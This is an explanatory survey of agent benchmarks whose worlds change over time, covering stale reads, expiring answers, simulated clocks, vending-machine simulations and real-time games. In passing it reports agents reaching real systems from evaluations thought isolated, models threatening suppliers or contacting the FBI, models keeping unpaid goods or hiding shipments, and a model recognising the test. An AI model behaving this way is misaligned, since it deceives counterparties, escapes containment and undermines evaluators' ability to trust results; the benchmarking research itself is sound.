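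The scores were likely to stay steady because the test sends calls to disabled tools straight to the simulator, so the agent still gets an answer. The steady scores are evidence that agents can use simulated responses about as well as real ones, but not that the responses are true. Guo and colleagues don't aim for true responses, and write that a simulated weather service needs only to return a reasonable temperature. Human annotators who compared 70 real APIs with their simulated versions had trouble telling them apart, and a reviewer judged 90% of a sample of 50 simulated responses reasonable. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent requests the temperature correctly and uses the number it gets, but not whether the agent has found the actual temperature.

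How often the server finds a stored response depends on which agents have used it before. The rate was about 97% for methods whose earlier runs had helped to fill the store, and 76% to 91% for newer models. With an earlier version of the store, which held 92% as many responses, the rate was only about 35% for all of these methods and models. Much of the coverage apparently came from recent runs by the same or similar agents. A new model will make new calls, which the server will pass to the current APIs or to the simulator, so some of the drift can return. Anyone reporting a StableToolBench score should therefore state which version of the store they used.

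The simulator can also change, because OpenAI may update GPT-4 Turbo. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) replaces GPT-4 Turbo with a model trained to imitate APIs. One version of this model is tuned on 110,700 samples of API data from StableToolBench. *ParaTool* (2026) still evaluates on StableToolBench and describes it as substantially more reproducible than ToolBench.

StableToolBench's stability removes most of what made the original live services dynamic. A repeated lookup returns the stored response no matter how much time has passed, even if the agent has written to the same service in between. Hui and colleagues class both StableToolBench and ToolBench as having no environment. StableToolBench has less persistent state than even τ-bench.

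### When a correct answer goes out of date

*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the live services and changes the grader instead. It has 231 tasks on 11 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. In one task, the agent must compare the Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL2 repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and fork (copy into its own account) the one with fewer open issues.

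Suppose a user asks an agent to fork whichever repository has fewer open issues, Qwen2.5-VL or DeepSeek-VL2. In March the counts are 40 and 55 (all counts here are invented), so an annotator records Qwen2.5-VL as the correct answer. By June they are 70 and 50. An agent that checks both counts in June and forks DeepSeek-VL2 has done what the user wanted but is marked wrong, while one that guesses Qwen2.5-VL without checking is marked correct.

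A few tasks with expired answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks in March, and 12 of the reference answers expire by June. A better model that would have solved 65 of the original tasks scores about 57 in June, if the expired tasks were of average difficulty. A leaderboard that lists both results would rank it below the first model.

Luo and colleagues wrote 84 programs to check results. Four check the format of the answer, and 32 compare it with a fixed value, such as a historical share price. The other 48 fetch the current correct value, such as the price of a future flight, the weather or the number of issues on GitHub. In June, one of these would request both issue counts again and check for a fork of DeepSeek-VL2. Luo and colleagues chose programs over a language-model judge partly because a judge's knowledge is fixed while the data changes.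 *MCP-Atlas* (2026) adds that such judges may score a long answer differently from a short correct one.

A checker that fetches the correct answer from a live service may do so after the answer has changed. If two repositories have 50 and 51 issues when the agent looks, and two people report problems with the first before the checker runs, a correct decision fails. A safer checker would save both counts at the start and end of the run and set aside any run in which their order changed. It would also need protection against errors in the service, because if GitHub returned the same wrong count to the agent and the checker, the checker would not detect the error.

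Luo and colleagues say that these checkers give stable results at different times. This is true of the verdicts, within the limits of timing, but the difficulty of a task can still change. Finding the cheapest direct flight is easier on a day with three flights than on a day with forty, so a model tested on the easier day has an advantage even if the answer key is correct on both days.

The results don't suggest that changing answers are harder to find. Of the 15 models for which Luo and colleagues break down the checks, nine passed a larger share of the current-truth checks than of the fixed-value ones. GPT-5 passed 66% of the current-truth checks and 62% of the fixed-value checks, while Claude Sonnet 4 passed 55% and 62%. The two kinds of check belong to different tasks, so the comparison is rough, and the models date from 2025. The pattern still makes sense, because the agent has to look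 up a current value instead of remembering an old one but seldom has to notice that the value has changed since the lookup.

### Websites whose tasks expire

A website's design and features can change as well as its data. *Mind2Web*, a 2023 dataset, pairs tasks with cached web pages and a reference sequence of actions. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled 650 *Mind2Web* tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference sequences. Sites had changed their structure or dropped features that the tasks needed.

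Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They left out sites whose bot protection would block the agent, and they promise to replace expired tasks with ones of similar difficulty. Replacement keeps the benchmark usable, but old and new scores may come from different sets of tasks. They rate difficulty by the number of steps a human annotator needs, which is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent.

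AssistantBench includes only tasks whose answers don't change over time, so its answer key stays valid, but it can't test whether an agent finds current information. Mind2Web-Live checks whether the agent reaches certain web addresses or page elements, so a site redesign can make a check fail even when the agent completes the task correctly.

Online-Mind2Web has no stored answers. Its language-model judge, WebJudge, lists the requirements of the task, selects the relevant screenshots from the run and decides whether the agent met them. Because the screenshots record the pages as the agent saw them, a later change to the site doesn't affect the verdict. WebJudge agreed with human annotators on 85.7% of runs on average when it used OpenAI's o4-mini. It can't detect a cheaper product on a page that the agent never opened.

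Tasks continued to expire. Before testing their agent in *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) removed blocked and outdated tasks, which cut Online-Mind2Web from 300 tasks to 280 and the older WebVoyager from 643 to 536. They warn that their results are not comparable with scores on the full sets. For training and diagnosis, they built 65 artificial websites on local servers, where every run starts from the same state.

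Even with the full set, comparisons over time are uncertain. SeeAct, a scaffold for web agents, completed 30.7% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks in the human evaluation by Xue and colleagues. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later reported 42.3% for SeeAct with GPT-5. The newer model may well account for most of the gain, but the websites may also have changed, and the two scores alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

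### Drift between runs and change within a run

The expired tasks and the outdated answer key are examples of drift between runs. The world changes between one model's test and another's, so the models face different tasks and their results are harder to compare. A change within a run can instead produce a stale read, which tests whether the agent notices that its information is out of date.

In live benchmarks, far more changes happen between evaluations than during a run, because runs last minutes and leaderboards last months. The longest runs that Xue and colleagues mention, by OpenAI's Operator agent, took up to 44 minutes. If a fact that a task depends on changes once every 60 days on average, the stale-read formula gives a chance of about 0.05% that it changes during a 44-minute run, and about 78% that it changes at least once in the 90 days between two evaluations. Fares and share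 prices change much faster and could well change during a run.

A change that occurs on a live service during a task rarely makes a useful test. One agent may lose the last cheap seat while another, tested an hour later, finds plenty. Unless somebody recorded the sale, evaluators can't distinguish the first agent's failure from any other. Hui and colleagues avoid this problem by building triggers into their tasks, so that every model can face the same disruption.

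An evaluator can reduce the effect of drift while still using live services. If all models attempt each task within the same hour, they face nearly the same prices and outages. Rerunning an old model alongside a new one also helps show whether the test has changed. If the old model scored 60% in March and scores 52% in June with the same settings, the June test is probably harder or partly broken, and the new model's result should be compared with the 52%. Rerunning the old model costs more than copying its score from a leaderboard, and it becomes impossible once the developer withdraws the model.

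### Side effects on real systems

An agent with live tools can also make changes that the evaluator can't easily undo. Some tasks in *MCP-Universe* have the agent create repositories and pull requests on GitHub, whereas its flight task only requires looking up a price. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) leaves out servers with persistent state because setting up their initial state, tracking changes and resetting them would make results harder to reproduce. A simulated environment should avoid this problem, but only if it is isolated from real systems. In 2026 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their agents had reached real systems from evaluations that the developers had believed to be isolated. Evaluators therefore need to check the isolation, for instance by trying to reach an outside address from within the environment and by logging all outgoing traffic during the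 run.

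## Simulated clocks that advance only when the agent acts

A benchmark can include passing time and outside changes without giving up control over them if its designers write the clock as well as the records. The world then has dates, deliveries and customers, but the date is a number stored in the simulation, and only the agent's actions increase it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeave*, a method for turning static tasks into changing ones, use a clock of this kind:

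c′ = c + D(a)

Here c is the simulated time before an action a, c′ is the time after it, and D(a) is the action's fixed duration. A scheduled event takes effect between actions, as soon as the clock has reached or passed the event's time. Generating text doesn't advance the clock, so a model that reasons for an hour before opening its inbox finds the same messages as one that opens it immediately.

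In this synchronous world, the delay in the stale-read formula is the total simulated duration of the actions between reading a value and using it. If every lookup takes five simulated minutes, an agent that reads a price, makes six other lookups and then buys is relying on a price 30 minutes old.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent a simulated vending machine business to run. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It can send and read email, search the web, and check its stored stock and cash balance. For physical work, it instructs a second agent that can fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices. The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, so it also has note-taking tools.

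Each tool call moves the clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. Another tool skips to the next day. Every morning the agent receives a report of what customers bought and whether it has new email. Suppliers' replies arrive at the start of a new day. Goods arrive a few days after an order, and the agent is notified by email.

The simulator calculates sales once a day. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose these are $2, ten cans a day and −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, which is 20% above the reference price, sales fall by 30% to seven cans. The simulator then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise. The web search is live and the suppliers' replies draw on current information about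 real companies, so the simulated world isn't completely closed.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens and take five to ten hours of wall-clock time. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Because the number of messages is limited, an agent that checks more often each day gets through fewer simulated days. o3-mini got furthest, reaching 222 simulated days at about nine messages per day. An agent that used 20 messages a day would reach only day 100, with less than half as much time as o3-mini to sell anything.

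Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. One person, with no prior knowledge of the task, also played for five hours.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean is not representative of any of its five runs. The model increased its net worth in only three of them, so those three must have averaged at least $3,370. In its worst run it sold nothing. One early mistake can ruin an entire run, so scores vary much more between runs than in a benchmark that averages many short tasks.

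Limited memory doesn't seem to explain the collapses. Across nine models, the day the memory filled up was barely correlated (0.17) with the day sales stopped, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full.

In one run, o3-mini stopped producing valid tool calls but kept writing, for about 1,300 messages, that it would now advance to the next day. Since only tool calls move the clock, the business presumably stayed on the same day, with no sales and no further fees.

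### A delivery due on day 3

In an invented example, an agent running a vending machine orders 60 cans on day 1, and the supplier confirms that they will arrive on day 3. The simulator will deliver them at 2 p.m. that day. The machine has enough cans to last through day 3 and normally sells eight a day at a profit of $1 each. Checking the storage takes five simulated minutes.

If the agent forgets the order and keeps skipping to the next day, it loses $8 in sales every day from day 4 and still pays the fee. If it schedules badly and doesn't order until day 3, the cans arrive on day 5 and the machine is empty all of day 4. Both errors reduce the final score.

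A third agent remembers the delivery and checks the storage at 9 a.m. on day 3. It finds nothing, because the delivery doesn't arrive until 2 p.m. If it checks again that afternoon, or skips to day 4 and reads the delivery notice, it can refill the machine without losing a sale. If it treats the first check as final, it may never sell the cans.

Backlund and Petersson found that most collapses began when the agent took the expected delivery date as proof that the goods had arrived. It told its helper to fill the machine in the morning and received an error because the delivery came later in the day. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier daily threats of legal action over goods that had in fact arrived. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. Waiting for the delivery email or checking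 the stock again would have solved the original problem.

The same design hides errors that depend on thinking time. Suppose the agent checks the storage at 1:50 p.m. and gets the result at 1:55. It then considers buying 20 cans from a nearby shop at a higher price. The simulated clock stays at 1:55 until the agent decides, whether it reasons for four seconds or forty minutes. In a real business, the van would have arrived during those forty minutes, and the agent would be paying extra for cans it no longer needed.

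In the simulation, a delivery can arrive during the five minutes that a call takes, but never while the agent is choosing its next call. Slow generation doesn't reduce sales either, so a model that takes a hundred times as long to choose its calls can earn the same profit. Gaia2's environment, by contrast, changes independently of the agent.

### Version 2 and the scores of 2026

Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, now lists the original version as deprecated. In its successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, every run covers a full simulated year and the score is the final bank balance. The research organization Epoch AI reports in its summary, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, that the new version adds dishonest suppliers, delayed or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. An expected delivery date is therefore less reliable than before, and checking again is more valuable. Because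 the length of a run is now set in days, checking often no longer shortens the selling period.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports early 2026 scores of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. By late September, several models had passed $10,000. The table combines the top of the leaderboard with three results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each model's average covers five or six runs.

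| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± 1,604 |

With so few runs, parts of the ranking are uncertain. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ by only $245, far less than the ± figure for either. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is more convincing. If the ± figures are standard deviations across five runs, the lead is about four standard errors. If they are standard errors, it is slightly less than two.

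According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000 a year, though this figure doesn't come from a person playing the game. Even GPT-6 Astra earns only about a quarter of that amount.

A high balance is only indirect evidence that an agent keeps track of time, because good pricing and hard bargaining also raise it. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and that Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending operations, argues more generally that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. To learn whether an agent missed a delivery, an analyst has to read the record of the run.

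Models can also learn the rules of a published simulation. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a November article from the Chinese outlet 新智元, relayed a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2. The model reportedly recognized the test and recalled from the paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a setup, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that a low score can reflect a model's suspicion of the test as well as its business skill.

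### Changes between working days

*ClawMark* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as office assistants and uses a much coarser clock. Each of its 100 tasks lasts two to six turns, and each turn is one working day. The agent works in a sandbox with files, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and a spreadsheet. Between turns, the benchmark's scripts change these records. The message that starts the next day mentions some of the changes but omits a little under half of them on average.

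In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for fire damage over six days. Overnight, a warehouse sensor log appears and a script overwrites the rate table, and the agent is not told about either change. An agent that relies on the previous day's rates will calculate the wrong amount.

The changes happen between turns, however many calls the agent makes. Only the agent changes the records during a turn, so an agent that rereads everything relevant each morning can rely on what it read until the evening. The start of a new day is also a cue to check for changes. Speed matters only if a turn exceeds the two-hour wall-clock limit.

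After each turn, small programs check the state of the services, with 1,537 checks across the benchmark. The main score is the weighted share of checks passed, and a stricter measure counts only tasks in which every check passes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest main score, 75.8%, but completed only 14% of tasks in full, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.6% and completed 20%. Both results come from single runs. In three full runs each, Kimi K2.6 ranged from 68.4% to 71.2% and GPT-5.4 from 72.0% to 73.0%, so the 1.2-point gap between the two Claude models may be noise.

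On the 73 tasks with exactly three turns, six of the seven models scored lower on day 2, after the first outside changes. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 80.6% to 69.0%. Meng and colleagues treat this as evidence that the changes cause difficulty. But day 2 also has different work and checks, and they don't compare it with the same tasks without the changes, so part of the drop may have other causes.

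Across the seven models, agents failed 56.5% of the checks for silent changes, compared with 31.6% of all checks. Only 45 checks test for silent changes, and they may be harder in other ways, but the difference is large. Agents also failed 53.6% of the checks that they had saved their results to the right service, so missing changes is not their only weakness.

Some tasks test whether an agent can wait. In one, a claimant presses for approval of a car insurance claim on day 3, but the technical report needed for the decision arrives on day 4. Kimi K2.5 approved the claim on day 3, which reduced its score on the task from 58.1% to 48.8%.

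### A home that changes every tenth of a second

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home in which temperature, humidity, light and air quality respond to 17 types of device. It updates the home in steps of 0.1 seconds. At each step, it adds up the effects of the active devices on a room's temperature, humidity and dust, then moves each value slightly toward the room's normal level. With the default settings and no active devices, temperature returns halfway to normal in about 58 minutes, humidity in about 69 seconds and dust in about 7 seconds. These changes are gradual and deterministic, unlike the overnight edits in *ClawMark*.

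SimuHome only partly belongs with benchmarks whose clocks advance when the agent acts. By default its clock runs in step with real time, and Seo and colleagues don't mention pausing it while the model generates text, so a slow model may face slightly different conditions than a fast one. Simulated time departs from real time when scheduled actions are checked. If a user asks for the lights to go off in ten minutes, the simulator waits until the agent has finished, then jumps forward to the target time and checks whether they are off.

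The 600 episodes cover six types of request, each with 50 feasible and 50 impossible cases. The table shows success rates and average completion times on four types of feasible request.

| Request | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Set a device now | 84%, 23 s | 86%, 79 s |
| Act at a set time | 50%, 27 s | 60%, 121 s |
| Act when a device finishes | 46%, 29 s | 72%, 135 s |
| Coordinate several devices | 34%, 30 s | 56%, 113 s |

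Scheduling is harder partly because the agent gets no immediate feedback. The scheduling tool confirms that it has stored the commands but doesn't check whether they will work, and it returns no error if they fail later. Seo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a second chance on its 85 failed scheduling tasks. They woke it every five simulated minutes and told it to inspect the home after the scheduled time, but didn't say whether the commands had worked. It recovered in seven cases. In a separate test, they told it that the devices were not in the expected state, and it recovered in 52, which suggests that it could often repair failures it had not noticed.

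When conditions change gradually, the score also depends on when the grader checks them. GPT-4.1 often told lights to brighten over two or three seconds, and the grader checked them before they had finished. Delaying the check by three seconds raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 44% to 62% on requests with an implied goal, such as a complaint that a room is too dark.

GPT-5.1 scheduled better than GPT-4.1 but took roughly four to five times as long, and it lost no points directly for the delay. Seo and colleagues consider even GPT-4.1's waits of up to 30 seconds a problem in a home, where people expect a light to respond almost at once.

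## Wall-clock limits and worlds that do not wait

A benchmark described as "temporal" may ask a model to reason about dates in a text, to finish before a deadline, or to act in a world that keeps changing while the model generates its answer. Slow thinking carries no penalty on a written scheduling problem. Under a deadline, it can make the model fail the task even if the world does not change. In a changing world, it can also make a sound plan wrong before the model has finished writing it. A high score in one of these settings is only weak evidence of how a model will perform in the others.

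### Scheduling problems on paper

*TCP* (Ding, Yan et al., 2025) tests scheduling with 600 written dialogues. In each, two colleagues discuss a project with three tasks, and a question about the best schedule follows. For example, one colleague might work from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. in Australia, while another might need an hour's rest after every four hours of work. A program generated the constraints and found each answer by exhaustive search. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned the constraints into natural conversation.

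The model reads the dialogue and answers without using tools. Its time isn't counted, and nothing in the project changes while it works, so extra reasoning carries no penalty. GPT-4.1 got 10% of the problems right when it answered directly, about the same as random guessing, and 58% when it reasoned step by step first. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length by default, reached 81%. These results are evidence that a model can work out a schedule, but they don't show that it can keep to one.

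### A deadline on a world that waits

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, put agents under a real time limit. They point out that the number of tokens a model generates is a poor measure of how long an agent takes, because the agent also waits for its tools. If round i of a task takes g_i seconds of generation and l_i seconds of tool latency, the total is

t = Σ (g_i + l_i)

Suppose two agents each have 600 seconds. One needs 5 seconds to generate a call and the other needs 20. The table shows how many full rounds each can complete.

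| Tool latency | 5-second agent | 20-second agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30 | 4 |
| 10 seconds | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 50 seconds | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |

When tools respond instantly, the slower agent has to achieve four times as much per round to keep up. When each tool call takes 50 seconds, it has to achieve only a quarter more, so a larger, more capable model is likely to do better even if it generates text slowly.

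Ma and colleagues ran six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four text adventure games in their benchmark Timely-Eval, including *Zork* and *Detective*. They used the same hardware for every model and added an artificial delay of zero, about 2, about 10 or about 50 seconds to each action. In *Detective*, with no delay and a time limit of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 14-billion and 32-billion models. With delays of about 50 seconds, the 32-billion model was best in all four games.

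The arithmetic predicts the reversal, but the evidence for the small model's advantage is narrower than the evidence for the large model's. In the other three games, Ma and colleagues report only that the largest model had no clear lead when tools were fast. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer did worse than the larger ones at every delay, so extra rounds didn't make up for weak play.

Timely-Eval is semidynamic, like chess with a clock. In *Zork*, for example, the mailbox stays closed until the agent opens it, whether the agent thinks for four seconds or forty. Only the time left changes during generation, so the timer is the only reading that becomes outdated. The benchmark varies the deadline and the speed of the tools but keeps the data, available actions and goal fixed.

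### Budgets based on a model's own pace

For most of Timely-Eval, Ma and colleagues first measure each model's normal pace and then set its time budget as a multiple of that pace, so the budget in seconds varies by model. In the games, the budget is the time the model would normally need for 30, 50, 100 or 200 steps. In four machine-learning tasks, where the agent writes code to train a classifier, it is one to five times the length of an average round. On ordinary reasoning questions, it is 0.75, 1, 2 or 3 times what the model took on that question without a limit, and a late answer counts as wrong.

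A model that took 8 seconds on a question therefore gets 6 seconds at the tightest setting, and one that took 80 gets 60. This is a fair test of whether a model can adjust to a deadline, but it removes most of the penalty for being slow, so it is of little use to someone who needs an answer within 10 seconds.

The next table shows the share of questions that models finished on time at 0.75 times their usual pace. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. The models could call a timer to see how many seconds had passed.

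| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 43% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 48% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 34% | 46% |
| TimelyLM-8B | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Even a model that didn't adjust its reasoning to the limit would finish some questions on time, because the length of its reasoning varies from run to run. On-time rates near a third are therefore weak evidence of adjustment. Ma and colleagues also found that the Qwen models' reasoning hardly lengthened when the budget grew. DeepSeek-V3.2 called the timer on every question and still missed the limit on two thirds of the AIME problems.

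TimelyLM-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B that Ma and colleagues trained to use its time, first on timed examples and then by reinforcement learning, a method they call Timely-RL. On reasoning questions, an answer that takes t seconds of a limit T earns the reward

- 0 if it is late,
- 0.1 if it is on time but wrong,
- 0.6 + 0.4 sin(πt / 2T) if it is on time and correct.

A correct answer after 10% of the limit earns 0.66, while one after 95% earns almost 1, so the model learns to use nearly all the time it has. That makes sense for an exam, where finishing early has no benefit, but it would do harm when booking a flight, because each extra second of thought increases the risk that another customer takes the last seat.

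The training raised on-time completion on AIME from 30% to 53%, and the timed examples alone raised it to 47%. Accuracy rose less, from 27% to 33%. TimelyLM also scored far above Qwen3-8B in the adventure games, with 27.5 points against 2.3 in *Zork*. But all four test games are among the 16 that Ma and colleagues list for training, so the higher game scores aren't evidence that the model would manage its time in a new game.

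### Games that move while the model reasons

Wen and colleagues base their Real-Time Reasoning Gym on the loop they propose, which has a reasoning limit and a default action. An agent that misses the limit can keep reasoning, but the state it is reasoning about no longer exists.

The Gym has three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it steers a growing snake toward apples that disappear after a while. In Overcooked, it prepares soup with a scripted partner that acts on its own. The default action is to keep moving in the same direction in the first two games and to stand idle in Overcooked. The cars, apples and partner cause external events, and the agent can see their effects in the next state it observes. The rules and the goal stay fixed.

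Wen and colleagues measure time in tokens. The game advances after every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens, however many seconds the hardware needs to generate them. They compared three kinds of agent built from DeepSeek models:

- The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chooses one action per step.
- The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons for as long as it needs, over several steps if necessary, and then carries out a sequence of moves.
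- AgileThinker runs both models at once. R1 reasons continuously, and near the end of each step V3 reads the latest state and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses an action.

In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later. R1 identified the trap, but it was still analysing the board from step 1 when the game had reached step 3, so its snake kept moving by default. In AgileThinker, V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning about the trap and turned toward a safer apple.

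The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty. A score of 1 is the best result seen in a game and 0 the worst, so the scores aren't success rates.

| Tokens per step | Planning | Reactive | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent goes from best to nearly useless as the time per step shrinks, although the games and the model stay the same. Most of the drop comes between 16,000 and 8,000 tokens per step, so testing it at only one of those speeds would be misleading. The reactive agent always answers in time but does badly on hard games. At 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

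AgileThinker doesn't always score highest. In Snake, the planning agent outscored it at the slowest speed (0.96 against 0.83), and the reactive agent outscored it at the fastest (0.48 against 0.42). When Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on hard games with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, the reactive agent was also slightly ahead in Freeway and Overcooked at 4,000 tokens per step. AgileThinker also runs two models in parallel, and the token clock doesn't count the extra computation.

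A simpler remedy is to cut off R1's reasoning at the end of each step and require an action. This worked badly, with an average score of 0.01. R1 played sensibly mainly when its reasoning fit within the limit, and it usually had no useful move when it was cut off.

### How long a step lasts

Even the Gym's highest time pressure leaves the agent a long time by human standards. Its shortest step allows 4,000 tokens, which take 80 seconds at 20 milliseconds per token and about three minutes at the rate Wen and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's own service, about 47 milliseconds per token. At that measured rate, the longest step lasts about 25 minutes. A person playing Snake has a fraction of a second per move. The planning agent's collapse is therefore a failure to decide within a few minutes, and a model that generates tokens ten times as fast could do the same amount of reasoning in under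 20 seconds.

To check the token clock, Wen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the total running time and token count of their runs, and the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.9986). They then ran the games on a real clock, with one step every six minutes, or about 8,000 tokens.

| Game | Planning | Reactive | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
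| Overcooked | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

In every game, the agents rank in the same order on the real clock as on the token clock, but individual scores differ. In Overcooked, the reactive agent scored 0.57 on the real clock and about 0.38 on the token clock. The token clock therefore seems good enough to rank these agents, but less reliable for predicting a particular score. The comparison covers only one provider's models, and the games have no tools whose latency could vary.

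All of this evidence comes from small games with few possible moves. Inaction usually does less harm to a booking agent than to an agent playing Snake, since doing nothing for three minutes seldom ends a booking task. The agent may still lose a fare, but it can then look for another. Gaia2's Time tasks, which involve everyday apps, are closer to booking work.

### Slowing the same task down

An agent can score low in a fast game because the game is too fast or because it would be hard at any speed. *GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) separates these explanations by running the same task at several speeds. The paper introduces 100 visual minigames in which an agent sees screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. In one, the agent must enter a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving, so a key may have moved by the time the click arrives.

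Each minigame can run live, at a slower speed, or with a pause while the agent chooses its action. Each also has a counterpart with the same goal and controls, but with the timing changed so the agent need not act in real time. Coding agents wrote the minigames, and each minigame includes a solver that has access to the program's internal state and confirms that the task is possible.

GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 9% of the hardest live tasks and 66% of their non-live counterparts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5% and 57%, respectively. The 4-point gap between the models on the live tasks is only four minigames, so it means little. The gap between the live tasks and their counterparts is far larger than chance could explain.

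The next table shows how Astra did on the original 100 tasks at different speeds.

| Speed | Low reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 8% | 9% |
| 4 times slower | – | 17% |
| 16 times slower | – | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |

More reasoning raises the score by 17 points when the game pauses while the agent thinks, but barely raises it when the game keeps running. Because the model, task and grader are the same in both cases, this is the clearest evidence so far that an agent's failures can come from its speed.

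The stale-read formula helps to explain the shape of these results. Slowing the world by a factor of s divides the delay d by s on the world's clock. Suppose that a relevant change happens once a second on average and the agent takes 10 seconds to act. Both rates are assumptions for illustration, although Aggarwal and Welleck say that agents often need more than 10 seconds per action. The chance that the agent acts on outdated information is then

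P(stale) = 1 − e^(−10/s)

This is almost 100% at normal speed, 92% at a quarter speed, 46% at a sixteenth and 14% at a sixty-fourth. So making the model modestly faster would change little in such a game, but making it much faster could change a lot.

Speed isn't the only obstacle, since Astra failed a quarter of the tasks even with pausing. Aggarwal and Welleck found that pausing raised the average score of GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, only from 6% to 30% across all difficulty levels. One of the two researchers also played 20 of the hardest minigames without having seen them before and passed nine, in about two minutes each. This 45% pass rate is rough because it comes from one player and 20 games, but it suggests that the live tasks are hard for people too.

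When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code, its live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. Astra wrote short programs that took their own screenshots, found the moving keys by matching images and clicked within 200 milliseconds. The model still took seconds or minutes to respond, but the fast part of the task no longer depended on it. Researchers who compare agents in a moving world therefore need to state whether the scaffold permits such programs. An agent that books flights could likewise write a small script to watch a fare and buy below a set price, if it can specify in advance what the script should do.

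### Screens that change before the click

Web pages and desktop programs usually change more slowly than these minigames, but a page can still reload or a notification appear while a model is choosing where to click. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, call an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid when the click arrives. They tried to reduce stale actions on 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, which include live dashboards, image carousels and browser games.

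NightWatch leaves the main agent unchanged and adds a small model (0.8 billion parameters) that watches the screen. It can interrupt the agent's reasoning when a dialog or error appears, cancel a click whose target has moved, and wake the agent as soon as a page stops changing, so that the agent doesn't have to wait a fixed number of seconds. In one colour-matching game, the agent took 5.8 seconds to generate a click on a cyan square, and the squares rotated in the meantime. NightWatch cancelled the click, which would have landed on orange, and the agent's next attempt succeeded.

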